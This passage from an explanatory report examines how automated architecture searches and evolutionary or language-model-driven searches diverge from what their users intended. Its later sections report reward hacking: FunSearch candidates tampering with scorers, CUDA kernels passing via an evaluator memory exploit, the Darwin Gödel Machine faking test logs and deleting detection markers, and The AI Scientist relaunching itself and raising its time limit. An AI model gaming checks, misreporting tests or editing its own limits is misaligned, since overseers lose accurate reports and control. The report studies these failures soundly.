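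The largest study concerns the threshold for "good enough". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose for individual voters too. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People had become harder to satisfy but still agreed on which model was better. A pipeline that ranks candidates against each other should therefore be less affected by this drift than one that stops when a candidate reaches a standard set a year ago. The drift hardly matters for a run that lasts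 one night.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) formally models intent that forms during the work. The user starts with a set of requirements, and the set can grow only when a response from the system touches on something the user would want but has not yet thought of, and so can't ask for. In this model, the developer who sleeps through a hundred experiments has the same intent the next morning, because they have seen none of the outputs that could have refined it. The model only lets requirements accumulate, however, whereas Shankar and colleagues observed that the participants who accepted "most" in place of "all" had relaxed one.

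Looking at outputs may reveal a preference the person already had or create a new one. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) treats which of these happens as an open question and suggests how to study it. If two people start with similar targets, see different sequences of proposals and end up wanting different things, the interaction has helped to create what they want. There may then be no complete intent at launch for the run to preserve, and it could at most preserve the person's chance to form one.

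*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) makes a related distinction between preferences that people have not yet formed, details they have left open, and decisions they have made but failed to communicate. The developer of the plant app might have decided that it must never identify a poisonous plant as edible, but forgotten to write this down. A better brief would fix that. They might also have no view on how the app should respond when it can't tell two species apart until they see this happen, in which case a more careful brief would not have helped.

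### When an incomplete score is good enough

In the plant example, the problem almost disappears if blurred photographs matter only a tenth as much, so that V = √a + 0.1√r. Moving from an even split to a = 100 now raises the value from 7.8 to 10. The first theorem still holds, since r falls to zero, but the best possible split gives only 10.05, so a search that ignores blurred photographs completely still gets the developer 99.5% of the possible value.

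Attributes also don't always compete. Early in a search, fixing a bug in the training code can improve the network on both clear and blurred photographs. The conflict begins once the easy improvements have run out, and the theory gives no way to predict when a particular search will reach that point.

A more recent theorem is more pessimistic about very capable optimizers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about their preferences a person must supply before it is safe to let a perfect optimizer maximise a fixed score based only on outcomes. In the simplest version, a share q of all outcomes is acceptable, the optimizer can reach any given outcome with probability p, and the person wants an acceptable result with probability v. They must then supply at least

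(1/p) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))] bits.

If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable and the optimizer can reach one in a million, a person needs a description of about 2.3 million bits to get an acceptable result even half the time. They don't know which outcomes the optimizer will be able to reach, so they have to describe enough acceptable ones to cover the possibilities.

The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is acceptable reveals nothing about any other. People can generalise much better than that, since a single rule about poisonous plants covers an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped so that all those in a group are equally good, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. They expect the required amount of information to stay impractically large, although they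 leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

But they also prove that, however little information the person supplies, some score and some limited amount of optimisation will leave that person better off than no optimisation at all, provided that the starting options are not all equally good. Stopping a search early is one way to limit it, so the budget the person sets at launch can protect the intent as well as save money. Marklund and colleagues add that most of the reward hacking in earlier research was harmless, and that designers can usually repair a score once they have seen how it fails.

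None of these results shows how large the gap is in a real pipeline. The developer can estimate the noise before launch by training the same network several times from different random starting points and scoring it on different samples of photographs. They can't run a similar test for wishes missing from the score, because they would first have to think of those wishes.

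## How does the goal change between the stages of architecture search and AutoML?

Fully training every candidate network usually takes too much computing time, so an architecture search judges most candidates by a quicker measure and fully trains only a few. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared the computing time per candidate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Full training took about four hours on a graphics card. Stopping weak candidates early cut the average to 19 minutes, and weight sharing, in which all candidates share one set of trained weights, cut it to 0.8 minutes.

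These savings make a search practical but also change what it selects for. The table follows a CIFAR-10 search with DARTS, a widely used method from 2018. A cell is a small block that the network repeats, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | What happens | What the stage favours |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | People choose the permitted operations and the overall layout | Designs that people thought worth listing |
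| Proxy search | The software trains a small network of 8 cells for 50 epochs, with all the operations mixed together | Operations that help the mixture |
| Ranking | The software keeps the operations with the largest shares in the mixture | Operations that gained a large share, whether or not they work well alone |
| Selection | The software builds 20-cell networks from the results of four searches, trains them for 100 epochs and keeps the best | Networks that learn fast at the new size |
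| Full training | The software trains the winner for 600 epochs | Accuracy on the benchmark |
| Deployment | The developer compresses the network and installs it on phones | Speed, and accuracy on users' own photographs |

The developer of the garden-plant app asks for accuracy throughout. But the stages before full training don't measure the finished network's accuracy, and full training measures accuracy before the network is compressed.

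### DARTS and its collapse into skip connections

The structure of a network is a set of discrete choices, which gradient descent can't adjust directly. *DARTS* (2018) gets around this by placing every permitted operation on each connection in the cell and mixing the outputs. For an input x, the connection produces

Σₒ wₒ · o(x), where wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₚ exp(αₚ)

Each αₒ is an adjustable number for operation o, and the formula turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The search alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights to reduce the loss on training data and adjusting the α values to reduce the loss on validation data. When the search ends, the software keeps the operations with the largest shares, deletes the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch. The developer therefore uses a different network from the mixture that the search optimised.

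In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) showed how badly this can go wrong by running DARTS on four simplified search spaces and three image datasets. In three of the spaces, DARTS filled almost every connection with skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and learn nothing. The fourth space offered a choice between a convolution, which applies learned filters to the image, and an operation that replaced its input with random noise. On CIFAR-10, DARTS chose the noise operation for five of the eight operations in the cell.

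To see when the search went wrong, Zela and colleagues built a space of only 81 architectures and trained all of them in advance. DARTS got close to the best one, but from around epoch 40 its choices became worse. A person watching the validation error of the mixture would not have noticed, because it went down as it should and stayed low.

Skip connections have an early advantage because they have no weights to train. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) explains that their outputs are more consistent at the start, when convolutions still apply nearly random filters. Skip connections gain a large share before the other operations become useful, which is then hard for the search to reverse.

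Deleting operations at the end of the search adds to the damage. Suppose a connection settles on 40% convolution, 35% skip and 25% pooling. Keeping only the convolution changes the shares to 100%, 0% and 0%. If the validation loss curves steeply around the values the search found, this change can sharply raise the loss of a mixture that performed well. Zela and colleagues measured this curvature for 24 architectures from one of their search spaces and found that it correlated strongly with the final test error (0.867, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship).

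They therefore stopped the search when the curvature had grown by more than a third in five epochs, and returned the architecture from before the increase. On CIFAR-10, the average test error fell from 4.66% to 3.05% in one search space and from 6.95% to 4.17% in the space with the noise operation. The fix uses no test data, but someone had to discover that the validation error was misleading before looking for a better signal.

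### Search against random choice

If a search loses much of its information between stages, it may do no better than picking a network at random from the same space. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues tested this with DARTS and two other leading methods, ENAS and NAO, in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They ran each search from ten different random starting points and trained the chosen networks the same way as randomly picked ones.

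On a language task, the random networks had an average perplexity of 60.13 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). ENAS averaged 59.88, DARTS 60.61 and NAO 61.99. On CIFAR-10, the random networks were about 96.5% accurate, and NAO, the best of the three methods, reached 96.86%. The advantages of NAO and ENAS over the random networks were statistically significant but were less than half a percentage point.

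Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) made a broader comparison in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, covering eight methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight networks found by the method and eight chosen at random from its search space. The searched networks were worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations, and only PDARTS beat random choice on all five datasets. The largest gain over random choice on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Changing how the networks were trained, without changing their structure, made a difference of more than three points.

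Li and Talwalkar asked whether random search, which tries many random networks and keeps the best, could match more elaborate methods. With weight sharing, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the language task, compared with 55.9 in their own run of DARTS, and an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.78% for DARTS. Random search with early stopping and no shared weights did slightly worse on both tasks, which suggests that the shared weights gave some useful information. But when they repeated the weight-sharing search on the language task with new random seeds, the perplexity was 56.5, about the same as with early stopping.

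The searches still returned good networks, because people had designed the spaces so well that almost any choice from them worked. This left little for a search to improve. Yu and colleagues used NASBench-101, a collection of 423,624 image networks with known accuracies, to test whether the searches could identify the best networks when there was more to gain. The best network in the collection had an accuracy of 95.06%, and the best that any of the three methods found in ten runs had 93.33%.

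### How well a cheap test ranks networks

A proxy doesn't need to predict a network's exact accuracy, but it does need to put the networks in roughly the right order. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's τ (tau). Take every possible pair of candidates and count the pairs that the proxy and full training put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

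A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a proxy with τ = 0.2 orders 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues trained all 32 networks in a small language-model space separately, ten times each, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from shared weights. The average τ was −0.004, no better than chance. For image networks, it was 0.441 in the smallest space they tried but only 0.195 in the largest, where more networks shared the same weights. *SGAS* (2019) reports a τ of 0.16 and −0.29 for two versions of DARTS, comparing the order during the search with the order after final training. At −0.29, the search put almost two thirds of the pairs in the wrong order.

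To check that the ranking caused the poor results, Yu and colleagues replaced the shared-weight scores in ENAS and NAO with true accuracies from NASBench-101. The chance that ENAS would beat random selection with the same budget rose from 7% to 90%, and for NAO it rose from 62% to 92%. Both algorithms therefore searched well when their goal was true accuracy.

Short training also changes how architectures rank. Li and Talwalkar trained the winners of four DARTS searches for 100 epochs and then for 600. The network that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after 600, and the one that ranked first after 600 had been third. The original DARTS procedure made its selection after 100 epochs, so it would have kept the worst of the four.

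Full training is not a perfect reference either. Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks twice, changing only the random seed, and the two rankings had a τ of 0.48, so they agreed on 74% of pairs. Some of a proxy's apparent mistakes are therefore due to noise in the full training run. When Yang and colleagues instead changed the number of cells, as DARTS does between its search and its final network, τ was 0.54 and some networks moved by as many as 18 places.

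### Where the problem stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on these failures. *confopt* (2025), a software library for comparing DARTS-type methods, describes three problems that a fair evaluation has to separate: the drop in performance after deleting operations, the excess of skip connections, and the poor ranking by small proxy networks.

How well shared weights rank networks now seems to depend heavily on the task and the search space. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), which studies models that estimate what students know, compared the two rankings for 50 random architectures and found correlations close to 1 on one of its accuracy measures. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) tested 150 architectures per task on hospital data and found that the shared-weight ranking was informative,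 but less so on some tasks than others.

A ranking that is good overall may still misorder the finalists, which are usually close in quality. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared the ranking of five finalists under shared weights with their ranking after separate training for 50 epochs. Of the ten pairs, six kept the same order, three reversed, and one had been tied under shared weights. With an adjustment for the tie, τ was about 0.316. Five networks are too few for a precise estimate, and a result for finalists is weak evidence about the ranking of the whole space.

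Some searches save even more by scoring networks before any training. *PrototypeNAS* (2026), a method for designing networks that run on microcontrollers, compared four such scores with accuracy after training and compression. Some scores correlated negatively with accuracy on some datasets, so choosing the network with the higher score would have tended to pick the worse one. For each dataset, at least one of the four worked well, so the method combines them. A developer who used only one would need to know in advance whether it suited their photographs.

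A language model can now produce the search space. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had a model design a network and then list alternatives for its parts. A conventional algorithm searched these alternatives. The system trained each candidate for 30% of the planned epochs and then trained the best eight in full. It beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks. The search space mattered more than the search algorithm. On three tasks, 160 random picks from the model's space did better than 1,000 from an older, more general one.

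But better validation scores did not always lead to better networks. On a task called Language, the model's design phase cut validation error after shortened training from 9.98% to 5.98%. The network it selected had a test error of 0.85%, compared with 0.32% for the first network it had proposed, once that network was fully trained. Jeong and colleagues list the gap between validation and test results as a limitation on two other tasks as well.

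### One agent, ten weeks

An agentic loop can have the same problem even without separate proxy and selection stages. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave a single agent an architecture problem and studied its work over about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly a hundred hypotheses, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

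The task was to design an image network without spatial attention, which vision transformers usually use to relate different parts of a picture. The network could use attention only between channels, the separate feature maps it computes from the image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem partly because standard recipes would not fit.

For each hypothesis, the agent wrote down its reasons, changed the code or settings, and submitted a training job. As in Karpathy's loop, it committed a change only if the score improved, and the new version then became the champion. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, and one early change accounted for about 80% of the gain. The agent then moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and raised accuracy from 81.34% to 83.37%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, accuracy rose only from 77.65% to 77.91%, and the final network was about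 a fifth larger than the starting one.

The commit-or-discard rule made this a greedy search, which accepts only steps that help immediately. Suppose that two changes each lower the score by 0.2 points alone but raise it by a full point together. The agent would try each change separately, discard both, and never reach the combination. It also could not return to an earlier design and develop it in a different direction. The person who launched the run wanted a good architecture, but the rule selected for a series of small improvements to the current one.

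The rule was also sensitive to noise. According to the paper, 9 of the 35 accepted changes improved accuracy by 0.05 percentage points or less, and four of those by only 0.01. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with a different seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted experiment with other seeds, so some of the champions may have been selected by chance.

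Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule and some to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several timid proposals in a row, even when the instructions allowed another bold one. Late in the run, it wrote in its notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the same design. They describe this explanation as a hypothesis because they never ran the agent under a different rule.

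Three training choices that had worked on CIFAR-10 turned out to be wrong on CIFAR-100:

- Switching off the blending of training images raised accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, bringing back a mild form of it added 0.77.
- Removing label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers, added 0.13 points on CIFAR-10. Restoring it added 0.30 on CIFAR-100.
- Removing drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training, added 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and cost 0.60 on CIFAR-100.

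The agent had carried over the old settings without checking them, and retested them only after people told it to retune the training at the new scale. The second phase also used a larger network and differed in other training details, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

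They also published what they call a complete record of human interventions:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Wrote the brief, with the question, constraints, budget and working procedure |
| During the first CIFAR-10 phase | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| Before the second CIFAR-10 phase | Gave it access to research papers, allowed code changes and required it to cite a source or admit that it had none |
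| Before CIFAR-100 | Raised the size limit, changed the dataset and told it to retune the training |
| During CIFAR-100 | Pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural changes |
| During CIFAR-100 | Made it read the whole log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document |
| Before ImageNet | Required bold hypotheses and a check of their novelty, and suggested five directions |
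| Start of ImageNet | Changed the main benchmark and set a procedure for screening and validation |
| End | Stopped the run when progress had stalled again |

Safdar and Saadeldin call these interventions strategic and say that the agent made all the tactical decisions. That is fair for individual experiments, but people did a lot to set the direction. The agent eventually tried versions of all five suggested ideas. The share of its hypotheses that involved code changes rose from 5% before the second CIFAR-10 phase to 76% afterwards, but several things had changed at once, so the effect of any one of them is unclear.

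The record is also slightly incomplete. An appendix mentions one to two hours a day of passive oversight during active phases, when people watched for failures and got the agent moving again, as well as a few technical repairs that the list leaves out. The run was much more autonomous than ordinary research, but people were still regularly involved during the ten weeks after launch.

In the experiment log, the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, 84.11%, belongs to an early experiment marked "discarded". It beat the baseline by 2.77 points and the final champion by 0.74. The published table has no column for reasons, so readers can't tell why it was discarded. The experiment may have exceeded a limit, used a longer training schedule or been a mistake.

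These results all come from one run of one agent on one problem, with no human researcher doing the same task for comparison. The rule's logic would make any agent that followed it search greedily, but how long progress stalls, which settings reverse and how cautious the agent becomes could differ in a second run.

### When the search space protects the intent

A search space protects the developer best when every network in it is acceptable. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and all reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. When they replaced the permitted operations with a deliberately inferior set, the distribution shifted by only 0.18 points. The human-designed layout accounted for most of the performance, so even a useless ranking of the networks could reduce accuracy only slightly. Zela and colleagues showed that adding one harmful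 operation, noise, can remove this protection.

The search space can also enforce any limit that software can check exactly. For example, if the developer sets a limit of five million parameters and the pipeline rejects every larger network, the limit holds even if the proxy is poor, as long as no later stage enlarges the network.

The search space can't enforce a wish that doesn't depend on the architecture. Whether the classifier recognises a foxglove as poisonous depends mostly on the photographs, labels and loss function used in training. The same network structure could learn to recognise the poisonous plant or to ignore it, so limiting the layers and connections doesn't rule out the dangerous result. The developer would have to build that wish into the training data or the score.

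Protection also depends on who writes the search space. In Jeong and colleagues' system, the language model writes the alternatives that the search chooses from. On one physics task, every alternative it wrote for the most important layers kept the same basic operation, so the search had no meaningful choice there. The developer of the plant app could read such a list before the search starts, but would need to know enough about networks to notice what was missing.

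When an agent can edit code, the limit on its actions may be only a sentence in its instructions. Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent not to train on the cluster's shared login computer, but early in the run it tried to. They then installed a script that rejected the command.

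## What have automated searches produced that nobody asked for?

Researchers who run automated searches have swapped stories about strange results for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected some of these stories from people who evolve programs, circuits and simulated robots. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and published them as a "greatest hits" collection, with the people behind each story as co-authors. The anecdotes fall into four categories:

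- *Misspecified fitness functions.* A fitness function is the score that decides which candidates reproduce. In these cases, the search raised the score without doing what the researcher wanted.
- *Unintended debugging.* The search exploited a bug in the software or hardware, usually one that the researcher didn't know about.
- *Exceeded expectations.* The search returned a legitimate solution that the researcher had not considered or had thought impossible.
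- *Convergence with biology.* The search produced something that also exists in nature. In Tierra, a population of self-copying programs that Tom Ray created in 1990, some programs became parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel that collects 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, from game-playing agents, language models and scientific research. Lehman and Clune worked on both this collection and the original.

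Neither collection counts the searches that ended uneventfully, so neither can show how often a search goes wrong. The 90 submissions could represent one run in a hundred if there were 9,000 runs, or one in a hundred thousand if there were nine million. Selection can also make unwanted results look more or less common than they are. Researchers submitted only results they thought were worth sending in, and the organisers then picked their favourites. But as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix the problem and publish only the final, successful experiments, and nobody can submit an exploit they never noticed. The anecdotes are better evidence of how a search can score well on a measure that experts thought reasonable without producing what they wanted. Estimating a rate requires a count of all runs, which now exists for some language-model agents.

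### Scores that left something out

The researcher Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without jumping.

Krcah then changed the score to measure how high a creature raised the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air as it somersaulted. The new score ruled out the towers, but a creature could still score highly without jumping.

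GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it, is closer to a research pipeline. The user writes a set of tests, and GenProg scores each candidate program by how many it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always gave an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none.

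A third GenProg experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when the files were missing. Someone who inspected only one of the other programs would have found nothing in its code to explain its score.

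Lehman and colleagues report several more cases with the same pattern:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| A lens system that somebody could build | Optical performance | A design twice as good as earlier ones, with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
| A new low-energy structure of carbon atoms | Energy, according to a physics model | All the atoms at the same point in space |
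| A network that learns which foods are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | A network that ignored the food and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always took turns |
| A good player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Games won | A player whose very distant moves made its opponents' programs run out of memory and crash |

The physicists corrected their energy model to stop atoms from overlapping. The next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Experts don't usually think to forbid a 20-metre lens or two atoms in one place, because no colleague would propose them.

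### Bugs, tests and a radio

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. It had to stop the plane without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. On a real ship, the same software would have applied an enormous force to the plane. Feldt became suspicious because he knew the problem should be hard, which the score did not take into account.

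A search can also exploit the difference between a test and normal operation. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster so he could examine another effect. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

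Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

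When a search runs on physical equipment, the surroundings can affect the score too. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a 2002 experiment with evolvable hardware, in which a board of programmable switches connected transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time, to see whether evolution would find another way. The score rewarded the right frequency, a steady rhythm and a strong output, even if that output was only noise.

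The search produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but when Bird and Layzell connected an oscilloscope, they saw that its signal fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Dharna and colleagues explain that the circuit was a radio receiver, which used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, and the signal was steady enough over that time to pass. Repeating the same test in the same room would not have revealed the problem, but a longer sample probably would have.

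### When a language model writes the candidates

Classical evolutionary search makes random changes, while a language model trained on a great deal of code can make purposeful ones. Alex Novikov, who worked on the program search FunSearch at Google DeepMind, told Dharna and colleagues that having a model write code and then running it to score it seems particularly prone to reward hacking. Some candidate programs altered the scoring program's inputs or shared variables. Others returned types of values that the scoring code did not expect, or trivial answers that it handled badly. One candidate found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. This resembles what happened with GenProg's answer files, but FunSearch's model could also use function names to guess what an imported library offered.

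A language model used as an evaluator has different weaknesses. In a system called ACES, one model wrote programming puzzles, and another read the code and labelled the skills each puzzle required. The researchers wanted puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. In one experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed advanced skills for its simple puzzles. The second model copied those skills into its labels, so the collection appeared more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

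A score that has worked for years can also fail when a stronger search uses it. In a standard task in the computer game NetHack, an agent must reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. Researchers trained an agent with rewards based on a language model's judgements of progress, and it was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, far more than earlier agents. But it had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the scoring code recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, so their results had not revealed the flaw in the score.

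In early 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics cards. The system translates an operation written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into a kernel, then tries to make it faster. Sakana reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times across 250 tasks and a maximum of 381 times.

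Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then said that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to a February update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster. In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, about a benchmark for the same kind of task, describes a related trick in which a kernel that does nothing still passes because the evaluator reads its output from reused memory.

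A kernel that skips its work takes almost no time, so such exploits distort the largest speed-ups most. They would badly distort the median only if they were common. Someone who launches such a search is likely to look first at the largest gains, which are the results most likely to be false. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, acknowledges that existing benchmarks have loopholes and introduces a benchmark that checks speed and correctness under more varied conditions.

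Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a 2025 case in which the brief explicitly prohibited the exploit. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and stores the versions in an archive. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. But the agent sometimes wrote a log of passing tests that it had never run. The log became part of the text it worked from, so in later steps it treated the code change as tested.

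The researchers asked the agent to fix its habit of inventing tool use. They added markers to help them detect invented tool use, and gave new versions higher scores the less often they detected it. Many versions reduced the problem. Others removed the markers, despite an instruction not to, and one of these got a perfect score. The researchers noticed the removal because the archive records every change from one version to the next.

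Krcah's creatures went against a wish that he hadn't managed to include in the score. Here, the researchers gave their wish as an instruction, but the score still rewarded versions that broke it. Adding a rule to the brief may make a model less likely to propose the forbidden change, but if a candidate breaks the rule anyway, a selection step that uses only the score will keep it if it scores well.

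### Did The AI Scientist escape its limits?

The best-known incident of this kind involves the first version of Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the system wrote code that relaunched its own experiment script, and copies multiplied until somebody had to intervene. In another run, it saved the model after every training update, which used nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an example in which it changed the limit from two hours to four.

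Many readers took this as an early case of an AI system breaking out of its constraints. Critics who examined the published code disagreed. They argued that the system had edited the experiment file, as instructed, and had not touched the separate program that runs the experiments and enforces its own time limit. They found no rule against changing the limit inside the experiment file. They also thought the relaunching was a misunderstanding. The instructions said that a certain command would be run after each change but didn't make clear that another program would run it, so the system could have taken this to mean that it had to add the command itself.

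The available evidence mostly supports the critics. The 2024 paper says that the relaunching code was in the experiment file. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, describes a system in which a coding assistant revises that file up to five times. The time-limit episode is harder to settle, because the example doesn't match the published experiment logs and seems to come from an earlier version of the code.

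Accounts also differ on how well the researchers had isolated the system. Dharna and colleagues, some of whom worked on The AI Scientist, say that it ran in a "controlled sandbox", an environment that limits what code can reach. The original paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends stricter isolation for other users. The original is probably more reliable, since it was written closer to the events and its authors had no reason to understate their precautions, so the system probably had few restrictions to escape.

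Even on the critics' reading, the system didn't do what the researchers wanted. The researchers wanted experiments that finished within two hours, but when one missed the deadline, the system tried to extend the deadline. The extra computing costs about the same whether the system misunderstood the limit or ignored it. A limit is only reliable if it is set somewhere the agent can't edit. Karpathy's five-minute limit has the same weakness.

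### Surprises that served the intent

Some unexpected results were better than what the researcher had in mind. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers to drive small two-wheeled robots towards a light. They wanted to know whether evolution would find the well-known textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops, which looked inefficient. The spinning robots still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design failed. They were also less sensitive to differences between individual robots and less likely to get stuck in corners.

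Mario Krenn had a similar experience in 2014 with a program that designed quantum optics experiments. He wanted more complex forms of entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measured properties depend on each other. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program had found a design with ten dimensions.

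After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out that the design was valid. The program had arranged the crystals so that all the photons came from one or the other, with quantum mechanics leaving both possibilities open, which gave another way to entangle them. The method resembled an experiment from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about. He and his colleagues then extended it to many other cases by hand. The result gave Krenn what he wanted and contradicted only his belief that nine was the limit of what was possible.

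In another experiment, researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed the physicists, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully. Krenn's assumption had only held his search back, whereas the physicists' assumption about the coils protected the reactor. A search program can't distinguish between these two kinds of assumption unless someone gives it the reasons behind them.

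The same result can also be welcome to one person and useless to another. Lehman and colleagues include Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit among the results that exceeded expectations. It could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and it partly relied on components that weren't connected to the main circuit. A researcher studying what evolution can do would be delighted with it. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on quirks of the particular chip, so it would be useless to a manufacturer who wanted to sell ten thousand of them.

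Some of the best results came from a person reading the output and changing the search. FunSearch looked for large cap sets, sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line, by evolving a short program that ranked the points. When the researchers read a high-scoring program, they noticed that it treated certain points identically and guessed that larger solutions with the same symmetry might exist. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions and quickly found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of cap sets. The researchers could not have asked for this symmetry at launch because they learned about it from the first search's output.

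A useful solution and an exploit can look the same at first. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for forwarding one of several input signals, and the search returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues expected to find a bug in the scoring, as Feldt had with his aircraft. They tested the rules on every possible input, and all the answers were correct. The solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. They could test every input because the number of inputs was limited. The developer of the plant app can't test a classifier on every possible photograph, so if its accuracy looks too good, they will have to find out how it gets its answers.

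## Do language-model agents carry out the plan they are given?

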